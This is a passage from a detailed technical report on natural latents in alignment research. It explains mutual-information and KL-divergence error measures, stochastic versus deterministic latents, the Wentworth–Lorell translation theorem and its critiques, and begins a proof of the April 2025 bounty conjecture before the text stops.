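# Natural latents: the open conjectures, the bounties offered for them, and how they were settled

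## What natural latents are and how their errors are measured

A natural latent is a variable that carries what several parts of a system have in common and that an observer can read off from any one of those parts. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any two well-separated portions of the gas, and once the temperature is known, observing one portion doesn't help predict anything more about the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, and they use natural latents to ask when two minds must have concepts that translate into each other. In April and May 2025 they offered small cash bounties for two precise conjectures about such variables. One attempted proof of the first conjecture failed, but in August 2026 Lorell produced another with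 language models, and a computer program checked it step by step. The second conjecture has a claimed counterexample. Both conjectures are about how large certain errors can get, so their meaning depends on how those errors are defined.

### Two models that make the same predictions

The blog post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who watch the same stream of numbers from one to six. Alice models the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob has trained a large neural network on them. The two give roughly the same odds on any bet they try to set up. Alice's model contains the bias of the die as a quantity, but nobody designed Bob's network to contain one, so we can ask whether anything inside the network corresponds to the bias.

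Two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous and that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) recall in *Natural Latents*.

Alignment researchers would like to do better than that. Those who work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) can try to reduce a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, but most of the value lies in matching something inside the network to something people think about. The same need comes up with goals. People cared about their friends and about good-looking trees long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The things they value are variables in their own models of the world. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of someone who asks an AI system for as many tulips as possible. That person needs the system's concept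 of a tulip to match their own.

A commenter on the Alice and Bob post pointed out that AI systems can learn from data that people can't learn much from. The framework allows this, because the two agents have to agree only about the part of the world under discussion. But that agreement is an assumption, and anyone applying the theory to a real network has to check it separately.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which motivates this work, is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world. One argument for the hypothesis comes from how people learn words. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all one-megabyte images into two groups, so finding the sorting that separates pictures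 with a dog from pictures without one by brute force would take around 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* estimates that people need one to five. They must therefore do nearly all the learning before they hear the word, which suggests that people looking at different dogs already notice the same patterns. This argument covers only humans, who share a brain design as well as an environment. For machines, Wentworth and Lorell point to interpretable features inside neural networks and to signs that separately trained networks end up with similar internal representations. All of this is evidence that concepts often converge in practice, and natural latents are an attempt to state conditions under which they must.

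### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The errors of a natural latent are amounts of information, measured in bits. A small experiment introduces the quantities involved. A bag holds two trick coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. X1 and X2 are the results of the flips, and Λ (the Greek capital lambda) is the identity of the coin.

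Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

Before any observation, the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so H(X1) = 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one sees X. Once one knows which coin it is, the odds are nine to one, so H(X1|Λ) = 0.469 bits. Seeing the first flip also reduces uncertainty about the second. The two match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so H(X2|X1) = 0.680 bits.

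Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that comes from learning another variable:

I(X1;X2) = H(X2) − H(X2|X1) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits

It comes out the same in either direction. Conditional mutual information is the drop that remains for someone who already knows a third variable. With the coin as the third variable,

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|X1,Λ) = 0.469 − 0.469 = 0

Whatever one flip reveals about the other, it reveals by way of the coin.

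The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same, and it grows when Q assigns low probability to things that often happen under P. Let P be the true distribution of the two flips, with probability 0.41 for each of the two matching results and 0.09 for each of the two mixed ones. Let Q be the belief of someone who thinks the flips are unrelated and gives each of the four results probability 0.25. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.82 × log2(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log2(0.09/0.25) = 0.320 bits. This is again the mutual information of the two flips, because the mutual information of any two variables is the KL divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

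### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain what people observe. Formally, it is a conditional distribution P[Λ|X], where X is the pair of observables X1 and X2. This distribution gives the probability of each value of the latent for each pair of observed values. The world fixes the distribution of X. Alice and Bob agree on that distribution, and each adds their own latent.

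*A visual guide to natural latents* also uses the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers, where someone measures the height and colour of each plant. The two measurements are correlated because the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red. Species is a latent that explains this correlation, and it has two properties.

- Mediation: among tulips alone, or among sunflowers alone, colour says nothing about height. Species accounts for the whole of the connection.
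- Redundancy: either measurement alone tells as much about the species as both together. Species contains nothing that belongs to height only or to colour only.

A latent with both properties carries all the information that the observables share, and only that. These properties hold relative to a particular body of data. For example, if somebody painted every tulip blue, the best latent would change.

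For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell compare the actual distribution of X1, X2 and Λ with the distribution that would hold if the condition were exactly true, and they take the KL divergence between the two as the error:

mediation error = D( P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ] )

first redundancy error = D( P[X1,X2,Λ] ‖ P[X1,X2] P[Λ|X1] )

On the right-hand side of the second line, the latent depends only on the first observable. The other redundancy error has P[Λ|X2] in place of P[Λ|X1].

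Both expressions reduce to conditional mutual informations. In the mediation error a factor P[Λ] cancels, in the redundancy error a factor P[X1,X2] cancels, and with E for the average over the true distribution what remains is

mediation: E log2 ( P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ)

redundancy: E log2 ( P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1] ) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2) = I(Λ;X2|X1)

Wentworth and Lorell usually work with the KL form, which they draw as Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. This suits their proofs, in which they combine diagrams and add up the errors. Other people have found the second form easier to calculate with. The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses it to reprove one of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems in a few lines of algebra, and Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) use it in *Small Steps Towards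 Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

In the trick coin example, the identity of the coin has no mediation error but a large redundancy error. The redundancy error is I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(X2|X1) − H(X2|X1,Λ) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits, because one flip leaves doubt about which coin it was and the second flip removes some of it. With so little data, there may be no latent that does much better. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of a coin of unknown bias. A latent that an observer can recover from the first flip alone holds at most one bit, so unless it is trivial, it amounts to the first flip. But the three flips are not independent given the first, and an observer cannot recover the first from the other two, so three flips have no good natural latent.

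### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

A stochastic natural latent with error ε is a latent that meets three conditions:

- I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε
- I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε
- I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

A deterministic natural latent with error ε keeps the mediation condition and asks for more on the other two:

- I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε
- H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε
- H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε

In either case, the latent is exact when ε = 0. The stochastic conditions require that the second observable adds little information about the latent once the first is known, while the deterministic conditions require that knowing the first leaves little uncertainty about the latent.

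The entropies come out of the same KL rule as the other errors. Wentworth and Lorell draw a diagram in which X1 stands between two copies of Λ. The copies always agree, and the diagram makes them independent given X1, which is possible only if X1 settles the value of Λ. The error of that diagram is

Σ P[x,λ] log2 ( P[x,λ] / (P[x] P[λ|x]²) ) = −Σ P[x,λ] log2 P[λ|x] = H(Λ|X1)

where x runs over the values of X1 and λ over those of Λ. This is what "approximately determined" means in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the post that sets out the deterministic version: the entropy that remains is close to zero. Low entropy does imply that a best guess at Λ from X1 is usually right (it fails with probability at most half the entropy in bits). The converse can break down, since a variable with an enormous number of possible values can keep a lot of entropy in the rare cases where the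 guess fails.

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell use "redundancy" for the entropy conditions and "natural latent" for a deterministic natural latent. In this report, "redundancy" means the weaker, mutual-information condition unless it is preceded by "deterministic".

The two definitions part ways over noise. Let Λ be a stochastic natural latent, and let N be the result of a die roll in another building, independent of everything else. Form a new latent from the pair (Λ,N). Its mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ,N), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ), since the roll has no bearing on the observables. For redundancy, the chain rule for mutual information gives

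I(Λ,N;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(N;X2|X1,Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + 0

and the same goes for the other redundancy error. All three stochastic errors stay exactly where they were, however much noise N contains. The deterministic errors do not, because H(Λ,N|X1) = H(Λ|X1) + H(N). A fair six-sided die adds log2 6, or 2.58 bits, to each of them.

In the other direction the implication is simple. For a latent with finitely many values,

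I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2) ≤ H(Λ|X1)

because entropy is never negative. A latent that meets the deterministic conditions within ε therefore meets the stochastic ones within ε too. The gap between the two errors is H(Λ|X1,X2), the uncertainty about the latent that survives even after someone has seen both observables. For the trick coins this comes to 0.258 bits: the deterministic redundancy error is 0.469, and the stochastic one is 0.211.

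A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post of August 2025, illustrates the two kinds of latent with a bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the person in the room has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are independent, and given the mirror, the skin provides almost no further information about the temperature. But the mirror isn't enough to determine the temperature in degrees. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one, while "warm enough to fog the mirror" is close to deterministic. Another commenter noted that the example works only if the fog and the goose pimples change over at about the same temperature, because otherwise the skin does provide further information.

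### Two strings that share their first k bits

A comment under Harwood and Gillen's post gives the cleanest exact case. Let X1 and X2 each be a string of 2k fair random bits. Their first k bits are identical, and all the remaining bits are independent. Let Λ be the shared half.

Someone who knows the shared half learns nothing about one string from the other, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. Both strings contain the shared half, so H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0. Λ is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent and, by the inequality above, also an exact stochastic one. Appending a coin flip to Λ leaves it an exact stochastic natural latent but raises each deterministic redundancy error to one bit.

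If Λ leaves out j of the shared bits, the strings still have those j bits in common once Λ is known, so the mediation error is j bits. If Λ has all the shared bits but also includes j of the private bits of X1, the mediation error is zero, but someone who has seen only X2 is missing j bits of Λ, so the redundancy error I(Λ;X1|X2) is j bits. Any pair of observables has a constant latent and a latent that copies X1. With k = 10, the constant latent has a mediation error of 10 bits and the copy has a redundancy error of 10 bits, so both are poor here even though a perfect latent exists.

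Wentworth and Lorell describe all exact cases in a similar way. If Λ is an exact deterministic natural latent, then one function of X1 and another function of X2 both give its value, so the two functions must agree with probability 1. This strictly constrains which values of X1 and X2 can occur together. Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. With its rows and columns suitably ordered, the table of joint probabilities has rectangular blocks with zeros everywhere else, and the latent is the label of the block. *A visual guide to natural latents* has a ten-by-ten table in which the probability is spread evenly over two five-by-five blocks, so the label carries exactly one bit, log2 10 − log2 5. The table for the strings has 2^k blocks, one for each value of the shared half.

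### Two batches of rolls of a biased die

Real data rarely contain true zeros, and Wentworth and Lorell's most frequent example is approximate. Someone rolls a die with an unknown bias many times. The rolls are independent given the bias, and one can estimate the bias from part of the rolls about as well as from all of them.

The bounds Wentworth and Lorell prove depend on how the rolls are divided into observables. If each of 1000 rolls is a separate observable, any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate as all 1000, but the bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the second 500 as X2. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses batches of 1000 rolls each.

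A coin, or two-faced die, gives a simple example. Let each batch be 1000 flips, let every bias between 0 and 1 be equally likely beforehand, and let Λ be the bias. The mediation error is exactly zero. Seeing the second batch after the first doubles the data, which sharpens the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2. The redundancy error, I(Λ;X2|X1), is therefore about log2 √2, or 0.5 bits. By the same large-sample approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information.

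The half-bit error does not shrink as the batches grow. With a million flips in each batch, the second batch still doubles the data, so it still adds half a bit of information about the bias. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the figure is two and a half bits. The information shared by the batches does grow, so the full-precision bias is an approximate natural latent only in the sense that its error becomes small relative to that shared information. This is consistent with the qualified wording in the posts, that an observer can estimate the bias "to reasonable precision".

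The deterministic errors are far larger because the flips reveal almost nothing about the later digits of the bias. After 1000 flips of a roughly fair coin, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.016, so the first decimal place is mostly settled, the second is doubtful, and the digits from the third on are close to random as far as the observer can tell. Written to six decimal places, the bias has an entropy of 19.9 bits, and one batch of flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about it. That leaves H(Λ|X1) at roughly 15.5 bits, compared with a stochastic redundancy error of half a bit for the same variable. Every further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits to the deterministic error and practically nothing to the stochastic one.

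One remedy is to drop the later digits. The extreme version keeps a single bit, which records whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. For this exact set-up, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that bit. Doubt remains only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which happens some 6% of the time. This latent does very well on the deterministic redundancy conditions but badly on mediation. It accounts for about 0.94 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share, so they still share some 2.9 bits once the latent is known.

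Keeping more digits lowers the mediation error but raises the deterministic redundancy errors, so one would look for a cut-off in between or a better way of merging values. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty on the conjecture that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too.

### The largest error and the sum of the errors

Each latent has three errors, and comparing two latents requires combining each one's errors into a single number. The definitions above use the largest, so a latent has error ε if none of the three exceeds ε. The alternative is to add them up. Harwood and Gillen state the problem using the largest error but score latents by the sum in their computer searches. The proof of August 2026 also concerns sums.

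The choice can change which latent is best. Here are the stochastic errors, in bits, of three latents for the two flips of a trick coin.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the coin | 0 | 0.211 and 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.422 |
| A constant | 0.320 | 0 and 0 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Copy of the first flip | 0 | 0 and 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The coin's identity is the best latent when ranked by largest error, but a constant is best when ranked by the sum of the errors, even though it carries no information, because its one error is smaller than the two errors of the coin's identity combined. Under the deterministic conditions, the constant and the copy keep the errors in the table because neither contains any noise, while the two redundancy errors of the coin's identity rise to 0.469 each. The constant is then best on both measures.

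Because the three errors are non-negative, their sum is at least as large as the largest error and at most three times as large. Suppose a theorem guarantees, for every stochastic natural latent, a deterministic one whose sum of errors is at most C times the stochastic sum. Then the largest deterministic error is at most 3C times the largest stochastic one. A theorem about largest errors converts into one about sums with the same factor of three. The choice of measure therefore doesn't affect whether a finite constant exists, but it can change the size of the constant by up to a factor of three.

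## The translation theorem: when one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they both observe, but each explains the observations with their own latent, and Alice doesn't know how Bob thinks. The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper gives the condition under which Alice can still be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

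### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables. They may disagree about everything else.
- They divide the observables into X1 and X2 in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture two separate places or times, though the mathematics doesn't require it.
- Each agent's latent mediates, so X1 and X2 are independent given Alice's latent and also independent given Bob's.

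Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a deterministic natural latent over X1 and X2. The result still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must still agree exactly about the observables.

Mediation requires Bob's model to account for all of the dependence between the two observables. If they are correlated, a constant latent fails this condition because it carries no information. The layers of a trained network can easily meet it. Suppose Bob is a network that predicts X2 from X1, with each layer feeding only the next. Everything that influences the prediction passes through every layer, so if the predictions are as good as X1 allows, the values in any one layer mediate between X1 and X2. If the predictions are slightly worse, the layer's mediation error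 is at most the average number of bits by which they fall short.

### Why a mediator determines every redund

A redund is a variable that satisfies redundancy, whether or not it also mediates. The theorem uses deterministic redunds, whose values can be worked out exactly from any single observable. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike, where a viewer can tell the bike's colour from any one of many small patches.

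Let M be any mediator and R any deterministic redund. In the exact case there are two functions such that

R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

Wentworth and Lorell's central step is to show that M determines R. Fix a value m of the mediator. Given m, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) always agree, because both equal R. Let p be the probability that R takes some value r, given m. The probability that both functions give r is p² by independence, and it is also p because they always agree. So p² = p, and p is 0 or 1. A single value of R therefore has probability 1 given m, and the function from M to R maps each m to that value.

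Put less formally, X1 and X2 both know R, and the mediator carries everything they have in common, so it must carry R.

In the approximate case, the same idea takes two lines of algebra. The first line splits the uncertainty about R into a part that X1 removes and a part that remains, and the second bounds the part that X1 removes:

H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1,M) ≤ I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1)

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X2;X1|M) + I(R;X1|X2,M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X2)

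Together they give

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each deterministic redundancy error is at most ε_red, the right-hand side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is the bound in the paper. Wentworth and Lorell derive this bound using diagrams. They start with M mediating between X1 and X2, then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. Each attachment adds ε_red to the error bound. In the resulting diagram, M separates the two copies of R, and the error is H(R|M).

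Wentworth and Lorell's worked example applies the bound to the two batches of 1000 coin flips. The mediator is the bias, with no error. The redund is a bit recording the more frequent side in the first batch, and its redundancy errors are zero and 0.058 bits. The general bound limits the uncertainty about this bit, given the bias, to 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave it as an exercise to track the two redundancy errors separately, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits by a large-sample approximation, so the bound is too high by at most a factor of three here.

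### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A deterministic natural latent is a mediator and a deterministic redund at once, and three facts follow.

A deterministic natural latent is the smallest mediator. Because it is a deterministic redund, every other mediator determines it and so contains at least as much information. It is also the largest deterministic redund, because it mediates and therefore determines all the others. It is unique up to relabelling, because any two natural latents determine each other. When both have error ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

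The two strings that share their first k bits illustrate these results. With k = 10, the natural latent is the ten shared bits. The full 20-bit first string is a mediator, and it contains those ten bits. The first bit alone is a deterministic redund, and it is a function of the ten bits. Any other exact natural latent is the same ten bits, encoded differently.

For some pairs of observables, no variable is both a mediator and a redund. Two flips of a trick coin can come out in any of four ways, so a function of the first flip always equals a function of the second only if both functions are constant. The only exact deterministic redund is therefore a constant. Because the flips are correlated, a constant doesn't mediate between them, so no exact natural latent exists.

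### Why nothing weaker is enough

The sufficiency half of the theorem is now immediate. Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is a deterministic redund, so his determines hers.

For the other half, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob can choose X1 itself as his latent. X1 is fixed once it is given, so it trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also have chosen X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. These are the two deterministic redundancy conditions. Together with mediation, which the theorem already assumes, they make her latent natural.

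The argument carries over to approximate guarantees, with a factor of two between the necessary and sufficient conditions. If Alice wants at most δ bits of uncertainty about her latent whichever exact mediator Bob uses, both of her deterministic redundancy errors must be at most δ. It is enough for both to be at most δ/2.

This half of the theorem depends on allowing Bob any mediator, including a raw copy of one observable. Wentworth and Lorell qualify the claim with "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob compressed his data heavily, or that he used a particular kind of network, a weaker condition on her latent might be enough.

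The theorem also guarantees translation in one direction only. Bob's latent may contain any amount of detail that Alice can't recover from hers, and she can translate his only if it is natural too. The proof that his latent determines hers doesn't use the fact that hers mediates between X1 and X2. Mediation makes her latent contain everything that X1 and X2 share. Without it, her latent could be a constant, which is a function of anything and so translates perfectly but carries no information.

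### Temperature as a latent over distant portions of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell use an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container as an example but don't do a calculation. X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Mediation holds approximately because chaotic motion leaves temperature as the only connection between the portions.

A rough calculation shows how good a natural latent the temperature is. Suppose each portion contains 10^18 atoms of a gas such as helium, which fill about 40 cubic millimetres at room conditions, and that we initially know only that the temperature lies in a 100-degree range around 300 kelvin. Suppose also that the portions are exactly independent given the temperature. The speeds of the atoms in one portion then determine the temperature to within about 2.5 × 10^-7 degrees, and the two portions share about 26 bits of information.

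To get a deterministic natural latent, one has to round the temperature. The errors, in bits, depend on where one rounds:

| Temperature rounded to the nearest | Mediation error | Each deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredth of a degree | 12.8 | below 0.001 |
| Millionth of a degree | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Billionth of a degree | practically 0 | 10 |

A reading to the nearest hundredth of a degree omits half of the information the portions share. A reading to the nearest billionth includes ten bits that cannot be determined from either portion. With a reading to the nearest millionth, all three errors are below one bit.

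Let Bob be any agent whose latent accounts for the connection between the two portions. He might track the energy per atom, the position and velocity of every atom in one portion, or a quantity that physicists have no name for. The temperature to a millionth of a degree has 26.6 bits of entropy. By the theorem, Bob's latent leaves at most about 1.3 of those bits undetermined, the sum of two terms that each round to 0.6.

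Wentworth and Lorell expect the same pattern in any process that runs long enough to scramble one part of its state while conserving another. The observables are then the state at the start and the state much later, and the natural latent is the conserved part.

### The version of March 2025

An earlier version of the paper, dated March 2025, has the same title and the same Alice and Bob but uses stochastic natural latents. In it, Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediator "bottlenecks" a redund, meaning that once one knows the mediator, the redund adds no information about the observables. The proof requires Alice's and Bob's latents to be independent given the observables, a condition they call "pesky".

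A small example shows why. Let X1 and X2 be two independent coin flips. Alice's latent is a third independent flip, and Bob's latent records whether that flip matches X1. Each latent alone is independent of the observables, so each meets the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly. But the two latents share their noise, the third flip, so somebody who knows both can work out X1. The conclusion therefore fails, because Alice's latent gives further information about X1 to somebody who already knows Bob's.

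Agreement about the observables doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't determine how the two latents relate to each other. Alice can always enforce independence by replacing her latent with a new draw from P[Λ|X], using fresh randomness. The new latent has the same statistical relation to the observables as the old one, but it is a different variable. The guarantee in the March version therefore applies to the latent Alice constructs rather than her original one, unless the original was already close to a function of the observables.

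The guarantee is also weaker, because Bob can use his latent to generate a value with the right statistical relation to the observables but can't in general recover Alice's actual value. Two natural latents are equivalent only in the information they carry about the observables, since each may contain its own randomness. The error bound is twice the sum of the errors on mediation, redundancy and the independence of the latents.

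The move to deterministic latents in September removed all of this. A deterministic redund has almost no noise of its own for Bob's latent to be correlated with, and the two-line derivation above does not involve the relation between the two latents. In the post that accompanied the September paper, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper mediocre and complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. They had known at the time that deterministic latents gave cleaner results, but kept the stochastic version because they worried that those results would apply to too little of the real world.

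That worry was reasonable. The September theorem doesn't cover the bias of a coin at full precision, which is a stochastic natural latent over two large batches of flips, with an error of half a bit. The two definitions of redundancy also differ when there are more than two observables. In March, a redund had to be recoverable after dropping any one observable, while in September each observable has to determine it alone. The September paper keeps the example of 999 of 1000 die rolls, but this shows redundancy only in the March sense. When the 1000 rolls are separate observables, the bias is far from meeting the September condition, because a single roll gives very little information about it.

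Wentworth and Lorell accepted the narrower definition because they believed they had proved the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture, the subject of their April 2025 bounty, which would have made the restriction harmless. They later added a note to the post that this proof had a fatal flaw. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, so it remained correct, but for almost a year, until the machine-checked proof of August 2026, nobody knew how many stochastic cases it covered. In the meantime, one could round by hand in a particular case, as with the gas, or use the March theorem and its constructed latent.

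### Objections about infinite systems and missing summaries

The most detailed criticism of Wentworth's programme predates both versions of the paper. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed his results up to then. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar hope at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote his own review soon after. Some of their objections no longer apply to the translation theorem, but others still apply fully.

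A criticism in both reviews was that the results concerned infinite limits. Wentworth's telephone theorem, for example, describes what information survives when it passes along an endless chain of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the concepts people care about involve finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has erased the information about it by the time one reaches another galaxy. Soares examined a related theorem about infinitely many variables and found an example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the finite values. He objected that the world contains finitely many windows, so the theorem did not apply to the concept of a window.

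Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and later admitted that they had turned out harder than he expected. The translation theorem answers this objection because it requires only two observables and its error bound is an explicit number of bits.

Soares also objected to a theorem that assumes a small summary of the data exists and derives a simple form for the distribution from that. He thought the existence of the summary was what needed explaining, and Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The translation theorem has a similar gap because it assumes that a natural latent exists. The paper describes when exact natural latents exist, but it doesn't show that trees or windows give rise to even approximate ones.

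Soares also suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it uses. Uniqueness partly answers this, because a given pair of observables has essentially one natural latent as long as the errors are small. But there are an enormous number of pairs, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them a mind will attend to.

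### Objections about encoding and the choice of variables

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling of data that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled data contain all the information in the original, but someone who needs the original can't practically recover it from them.

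This objection concerns what the theorem means by "translation". If Bob's latent is a one-way scrambling of X1, it still mediates, and Alice's latent is still a function of it, but nobody could compute that function in practice. The network that predicts X2 from X1 has a milder form of the same problem. Its input layer is X1, which mediates as well as any later layer does. So the theorem can hold for a network in which no single unit or simple combination of units corresponds to Alice's concept. Knowing that a network contains the temperature is not enough to find it there. Wentworth fully agreed with the objection in 2023 and described encoding as his main work at the time, but the theorem of September 2025 is still purely about information. The paper leaves agents with "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

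A further problem is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line, both on the positive side or both on the negative side. The side can be worked out from either particle's position, so it is redundant information. But physicists could equally describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side can then be worked out only from the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant.

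Wentworth replied that locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, into patches of space and time, and that how one describes each patch internally makes no difference. The second claim is true for the theorem, since relabelling the values of X1 alone leaves every error unchanged. One critic answered that it is reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and that many small local changes in sequence can add up to a global one.

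The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob split the data in the same way. This assumption is plausible for two people looking at two halves of a container of gas. It is harder to justify for a person and an AI system that takes in a stream of text or sensor readings, and would need separate evidence in that case.

A related criticism, from Chan, Lang and Jenner, is that the mathematical definition covers all the redundant information at once without dividing it into individual concepts. For example, a gear has both a temperature and a rotation speed, and one can estimate either from any small patch of it. Because the latent is unique only up to relabelling, the pair of temperature and speed is the same latent as the pair of their sum and difference in some choice of units. Alice can translate her temperature into Bob's terms, but she can translate any mixture of temperature and speed equally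 well, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the quantity that has a name.

### Whether real minds use natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis includes a claim about the world and one about minds. According to the entry *Natural Abstraction* on the forum LessWrong, what matters about a system from far away is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people use. The translation theorem proves neither claim, since it would hold even if natural latents were rare and no mind represented one.

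Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted a selection theorem, a proof that training or evolution pushes minds towards natural abstractions. The September paper gives informal arguments instead. A system has reason to keep only the smallest mediator if it must predict one observable from another through a narrow channel, and to track what every input reveals if it must cope with the loss of any one input. Both arguments are sensible, but nobody has derived how strong these pressures are in real training.

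The similarities between separately trained networks could make up for the missing proof, but a sceptic can attribute them to the similar designs of many networks and to training on photographs, text and code that people produced. One can respond that agreement should grow as training data become more varied. The sceptic can answer that even the most varied data contain only what human instruments recorded at scales that interested humans.

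This argument doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the agents agree about the observables, whatever the source of that agreement. It does weaken the inference from today's networks to a system with very different data. Wentworth's reply starts with the physics of gases, where a handful of quantities such as energy, volume and particle number summarise everything that helps to predict a gas's later motion, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. This is persuasive for gases, but the case that every observer would find the same summary is much less developed for tulips or human values. Comparing networks trained on data with little overlap would be more informative than finding further agreement among networks trained on the same internet data.

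In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that no major experiment had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He said the details he hadn't yet worked out were those where it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

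## The April 2025 bounty on stochastic and deterministic natural latents

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 on LessWrong for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent Λ exists with error ε, a deterministic natural latent Δ also exists with error "roughly ε". This can be written as an error of at most Cε, where C is a small constant that is the same for every distribution. Any such Δ would do, even if it isn't a simplified version of Λ.

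Without a limit on C, the claim would be trivial. A constant latent is always deterministic, and its only error is the mediation error I(X1;X2), so a deterministic natural latent with some error exists for any pair of observables. A proof with a small C would have let Wentworth and Lorell work only with deterministic latents and still cover all the cases they cared about.

### Why the conjecture holds when the errors are zero

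Suppose Λ meets all three stochastic conditions exactly. By redundancy, every pair of values (x1, x2) that can occur together satisfies

P[Λ|x1] = P[Λ|x1,x2] = P[Λ|x2]

We can draw a line between x1 and x2 whenever that pair has positive probability. The values at the two ends of a line give the same distribution over the latent, and so do any two values joined by a chain of lines. Values joined by chains form blocks, with no lines between blocks.

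Let B be the block label. Each value of X1 lies in only one block, as does each value of X2, so H(B|X1) = H(B|X2) = 0. B is therefore an exact deterministic redund.

B must also mediate. Λ is a mediator, and a mediator determines every deterministic redund, so each value λ goes with a single block. Within a block, Λ has the same distribution whatever the observables are, which makes Λ independent of them once the block is known. For any λ that goes with block b, this gives

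P[x1,x2|b] = P[x1,x2|λ] = P[x1|λ] P[x2|λ]

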